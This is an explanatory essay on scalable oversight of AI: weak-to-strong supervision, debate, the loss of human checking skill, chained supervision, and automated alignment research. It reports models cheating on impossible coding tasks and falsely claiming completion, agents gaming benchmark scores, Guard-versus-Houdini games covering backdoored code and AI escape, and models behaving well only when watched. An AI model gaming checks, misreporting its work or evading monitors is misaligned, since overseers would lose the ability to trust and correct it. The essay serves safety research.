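If training raised the probability of a response from 10% to 20%, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. Under the formula for the optimal policy, this log ratio equals the teacher's original reward divided by β, apart from a constant for each question. The student can therefore learn from the teacher's reward without copying the teacher's limitations. Its score rose to 63.1%. But that reward came from automatic checks of the teacher's answers. If the teacher had been trained with a flawed reward model, the student would learn that model's flaws by the same formula.

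Jin and colleagues, who use the weak model as a critic instead of a labeller, also need correct answers to select the critiques.

### Which errors a student inherits

Weak-to-strong experiments are informative about human oversight only if the strong model responds to a weak model's mistakes much as it would to a person's. Theoretical work has begun to identify which mistakes the strong model picks up. According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the harmful errors are on the parts of a task that the strong model's internal representations would let it learn but the weak model's do not.

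Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that learn by linear methods, with squared error as the measure. In the simplest case, the student can represent some patterns and ignores the rest. The errors are then

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

where A is the error the student would still make with perfect labels. The student beats its supervisor when the filtered part is larger than A. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the larger component of the error. Supervisors who look equally good can therefore produce very different students.

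Developers can't always determine from unlabelled examples, however many they collect, whether a student has lower error than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations where the supervisors' labels and the students' predictions are identical but the correct answers differ. The student's squared error is lower than its supervisor's in one situation (8.25 against 11.25) and higher in the other (4.25 against 3.25). Distinguishing the two requires some correct labels. The number of correct labels needed to choose among supervisors depends on the number of supervisors and how their students differ, not on the size of the student's representation, so it may be small. The proofs don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, which isn't linear.

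By Li and Cai's argument, the most accurate supervisor doesn't always produce the best student, which also complicates methods that combine several supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learns how much weight to give each weak model, and it usually gives the most to the most accurate one without outside guidance.

### Small models and people

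Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because future models could easily imitate people. Their students had no special training in predicting small models, but language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a highly capable one will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. Human supervision could then resemble the experiment in which the question included the supervisor's verdict and almost all the benefit disappeared.

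Some human biases are regular enough for a model to learn, such as the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found among raters. This could matter for Overlap Density, one of the automated researchers' methods, which keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal representations. It selects them partly by testing whether the student's representation of a comparison predicts its label. The method reached a PGR of 0.75 with the small Qwen teacher, which suggests that many of the teacher's mistakes were hard to predict from the student's representations. If human raters consistently prefer agreeable responses, the same test could keep their biased labels because those labels are predictable.

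The other difference that concerns Burns and colleagues is that the students had probably seen many of the answers during pretraining. Simple science questions are common on the internet, but it may contain nothing about abilities that no person has. They tested this with image models that had learned from pictures without labels. A weak image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6% supervised a student whose ceiling was 74.9%, and the student reached 64.2%, a PGR of about 0.42. So a student can recover knowledge that it never saw in labelled form, although people can recognise the categories in this test.

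People also tend to make most of their mistakes on hard questions. Burns and colleagues imitated this by training models only on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles, which represent the cases where a supervisor would most need help, they did no better than before training and sometimes slightly worse.

The 2024 paper *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* estimates how reliable each weak label is by questioning the supervisor several times. It cautions that the subjectivity and variability of human labels could cause problems that this technique doesn't fully address. Repeated questions can reveal a supervisor who is unsure, but someone with a firm false belief will give the same answer each time. Uzunoğlu's trust network is even harder to adapt to human supervision, because it uses the teacher's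 internal activity, which developers can't read in a human rater.

Burns and colleagues suggested testing the analogy by having third-graders, who are about eight years old, supervise today's strongest models. The children would make human mistakes, and adults could check the results. Even then, a child who misreads a story may not make the same kind of mistake as an expert who approves a false proof.

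## Whether the gaps can be closed

Developers can narrow the copying gap with larger reward models and fresh comparisons. The judgement gap is harder to narrow, because more data of the same kind repeats the evaluators' mistakes. The case that people can still keep it small, even when they supervise systems more capable than themselves, rests on three premises:

- Checking work is easier than producing it.
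- AI help lets people check work that they couldn't check alone.
- Each system that people supervise successfully can help them supervise the next, more capable one.

### Checking is easier than producing

Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but anybody with a calculator can multiply the factors to check them. On some tasks, language models are also better at checking solutions than at producing them, as all five debater models were in Elasky's experiments. When checking is easier, a supervisor can be weaker than the system it supervises and still give it a reliable reward.

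In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that it doesn't hold for some of the most important tasks. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task "crisp" if experts can verify success and "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

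Whether the premise holds also depends on how the work was produced. A check that catches most of a student's mistakes may catch few of a model's if training rewarded the model for passing that check, as happened with the programs in Wen and Zhong's experiment.

One reply is that supervisors can split a hard question into parts. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps if people judge each part more accurately than they would judge the whole, but they leave open how often this is true of research on AI safety. Another reply is that science has progressed even though individuals often judged poorly, because later experiments exposed the errors. But such correction only works if people can recover from the mistakes, and researchers who wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe may not find out until after they have released it. The premise is therefore well supported for mathematics and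 code, but much less so for deciding whether a system will behave well in situations too dangerous to test.

### AI help extends what people can check

In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, the lead author of the 2023 debate study, gives the example of an AI system that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. Supervisors who don't understand the science can't tell whether the report is correct, so they need another AI system's help to give useful feedback. The experiments with written critiques showed that such help can work.

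Supervisors may also believe a helper that is wrong, as Bowman's overconfident participants did on MMLU. Over time, people who rely on AI help may also lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sums this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper builds on what Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation: the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails.

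AI agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could reinforce poor oversight, because careless approvals can become part of the next model's reward if developers train it on users' feedback.

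Some of the closest evidence for a loss of skill comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at several medical centres. After the centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas (growths that can become cancerous), the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in effort or patient mix could explain some of the fall. Gan and Gan acknowledge that no existing evidence isolates lost practice as the cause.

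One mathematical model shows how better AI help could leave people less prepared to work without it. In the model, an organisation pays to keep its staff skilled and uses an automated checker that sometimes fails. A better checker makes human skill less valuable while it works, so the organisation invests less in skill. In a numerical example, the best checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3%, but the organisation stops routine practice altogether. When the checker first fails, its staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at an organisation with the weakest checker.

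Retraining people after a failure comes too late to prevent this. If new training takes four periods to become effective and skill declines by 10% each period, an organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs, because 1 / 0.9³ = 1.37.

Regular practice can preserve the skill. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep active status. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparable measures for AI agents, such as rotating supervisors, teaching them to recognise fatigue and designing software that makes them stop and think at important moments.

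Practice can only maintain abilities people already have. If a system's work has always been too hard for its supervisors, they depend on the helper's honesty or on a rival system that exposes its mistakes. They still need enough skill to judge the smaller questions that either one gives them.

### Each system can help supervise the next

Suppose people trust one AI system, use it to supervise a slightly more capable one, and repeat this for five steps. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten steps, the figure is about 60%.

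Correlated failures can raise the chance that all five steps succeed. Suppose there is a 4% chance that every step relies on the same false assumption, such as that a certain test measures honesty, and they all fail. Otherwise, each step succeeds 99% of the time. Any single step still succeeds about 95% of the time, but all five succeed 0.96 × 0.99⁵, or about 91%, of the time. This is higher than if the steps failed independently, because failures that happen together leave more cases without any.

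The same correlation makes backup checks far less useful. If developers ran three independent checks at each step, and each check missed a dangerous system 5% of the time, all three would miss it only once in 8,000 cases. But if all the checks share the false assumption, the chance of failure stays at about 4% however many checks developers add. The checks would also agree, which could make developers more confident in a wrong result.

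The success rate may also fall from step to step as the systems become harder to supervise. If the rates were 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%, each given that the earlier steps had succeeded, all five steps would succeed only 44% of the time.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate such rates from experiments. They had language models play games between a "Guard", which acts as the supervisor, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the supervision. They used the results to give each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in points into a chance of winning:

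P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then measured how a model's rating in each game changed with its general ability, which they approximated with its Chatbot Arena rating.

The table shows their estimates for a first Guard 400 points behind the final Houdini in general ability. Intermediate models can act as Guards along the way.

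| Game | How the Houdini wins | Estimated oversight success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | One secret Mafia player eliminates villagers without being voted out | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge chooses the wrong side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A program with a hidden flaw passes its tests and the Guard's inspection | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI system escapes from a fictional company within five simulated months | 9.4% |

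A judge who guessed would be right in half the debates, so a success rate of 51.7% is little better than chance. Success generally falls further as the difference in ability grows.

These estimates already assume the best number of steps. Smaller steps are easier, but taking more of them adds chances to fail. In one of the paper's illustrative settings, a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. The final Houdini has 500 points more general ability than the first Guard, which puts it 300 points ahead in the game. The formula gives a 15% chance of success with a single step. With two steps, each has a 43% chance of success, for an 18% chance that both succeed. With three, each has a 55% chance, but the chance that all succeed falls to 16%.

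Some of the results favour the supervisor. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general ability improved the Guard's rating more than the Houdini's. In Backdoor Code it improved the Houdini's rating more, mainly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder for the Guard to detect.

Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive instead of training them to, and treated the steps as independent. Role-playing an escape is also very different from escaping. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the supervision of real systems, especially newer ones. The method may be more useful than the percentages, because developers could use it to measure how quickly their own supervision fails as the gap in ability grows, and choose the size of each step accordingly.

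The paper also considers repeating the whole process. If developers ran the five-step process once a year, with its 77% success rate each time, and any failure meant losing control permanently, people would have a 50% chance of keeping control for about 2.7 years.

### Handing the problem to AI researchers

Jan Leike, who proposed recursive reward modelling, wants AI systems to take over much of the research on how to supervise their successors. He co-led a team at OpenAI that announced this goal in 2023, and he now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend.

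Leike doesn't think researchers are ready to align systems smarter than people. But, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he hopes they can solve the "much easier" problem of building a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. People would then need to supervise models only up to roughly human ability, where they can still check much of the work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, add that promising research directions far outnumber the people to pursue them.

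In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a larger test of automated research than the company's April study. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

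For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the distance a method had closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. This made it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting one benchmark.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor.

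For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance and the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

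The agents' methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected methods that clearly harmed mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following, but their tests could miss a fall of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten of the reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Any one of these falls could be due to chance, but the consistency across all ten suggests that the decline is real.

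One experiment resembled a single step of the process in which each system supervises the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet 5 had used that same audit to improve its data, so the audit wasn't an independent test.

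The researchers also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and reviewed the suspicious cases, so it may have missed tricks that a different reviewer would notice.

All these results depend on a benchmark that shows whether a method works. The version of the study titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to optimise if a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

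Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could fail in these cases even if the AIs doing it aren't trying to sabotage it. The research has to produce a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is secretly pursuing its own objective. No test measures this directly, so somebody has to judge what the available evidence implies and how to combine it.

Suppose developers start with even odds that a system is secretly pursuing its own objective, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds that the system is safe become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves a risk of about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same assumption and together amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are 2 to 1 and the risk is 33%. An assessment that wrongly treats the papers as independent could therefore badly understate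 the risk, even if every paper reports its result correctly.

Human researchers also make such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to find. Training for human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more research than people can read carefully. Some mistakes may also be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that researchers are checking it for scheming.

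Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because they would lose reward for it. Developers can catch many of these failures now, but a model that helps train its successor could pass on the ones they miss.

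The August study and the argument by Bowkis and colleagues are compatible. The study supports automating research where a good measure of success exists. Neither paper shows whether agents that do well on such research would also produce reliable safety assessments.

### What would change researchers' minds

Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the original debate proposal and the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. He accepts that AI help can extend human checking under certain conditions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), which he also co-wrote, states that debate would give systems the right training signal if researchers solved the problems of exploration and obfuscated arguments, and people gave good answers to the questions they were asked.

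In an online comment, Irving says that experiments since the original debate paper have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He wants more experiments with human participants and data sets designed to expose the problem. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing agents on research projects that are finished, so researchers know the right conclusion, but too recent to be in the agents' training data. In another proposed test, one team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. If people with AI help succeeded at such tasks, it would strengthen the case that they can check work beyond their own ability.

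Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, questions how strongly current success supports the premise that checking is easier. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he argues that supervising less capable systems is relatively easy because people can read what a system did and correct it. Supervisors lose this source of ground truth when the system is smarter than they are. He thought that people could still understand what current models were doing, so the difficult version of the problem had not yet appeared.

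Leike largely agrees about the present evidence. In January 2026 he said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman, a remark that Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* also reports. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute goes further, telling Transformer that good behaviour in a limited assistant role is very little evidence of how more capable systems will behave when working independently.

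Hubinger calls automating alignment research "a very good plan" but thinks people still need to work on the hardest problems. They may have to solve some of those problems before they can trust the automated researcher, and they need experience with the problems to judge its progress. Competition between developers could also leave the automated researcher too little time to finish.

Hubinger also worries that a system could behave well under supervision for the wrong reasons and then behave badly where nobody can check. Even a perfect judge of its outputs would miss this during training. He therefore wants researchers to examine models' internal activity, which he thinks need not become harder to supervise as models improve. He expects the strongest evidence for a training method to come from model organisms, which are systems deliberately made misaligned, because researchers then know what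 a successful method should find or prevent.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, iterated amplification and debate, doubts that the current fixes are enough. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, he calls them "promising but partial". He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build the technology as quickly and easily as they can, though he says any such number is subjective. He doesn't rule out supervision eventually keeping up, but he thinks developers may need to slow down or stop their current work.

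Rob Wiblin, who introduces the lectures, says that Christiano now works mainly at the Alignment Research Center on a theoretical alternative in case today's methods fail completely. In his summary of the lectures, Wiblin adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A fall in detected cheating is therefore weak evidence that a fix works. Stronger evidence would come from tasks where researchers know about every opportunity to cheat, including those that the detector used in training would miss.
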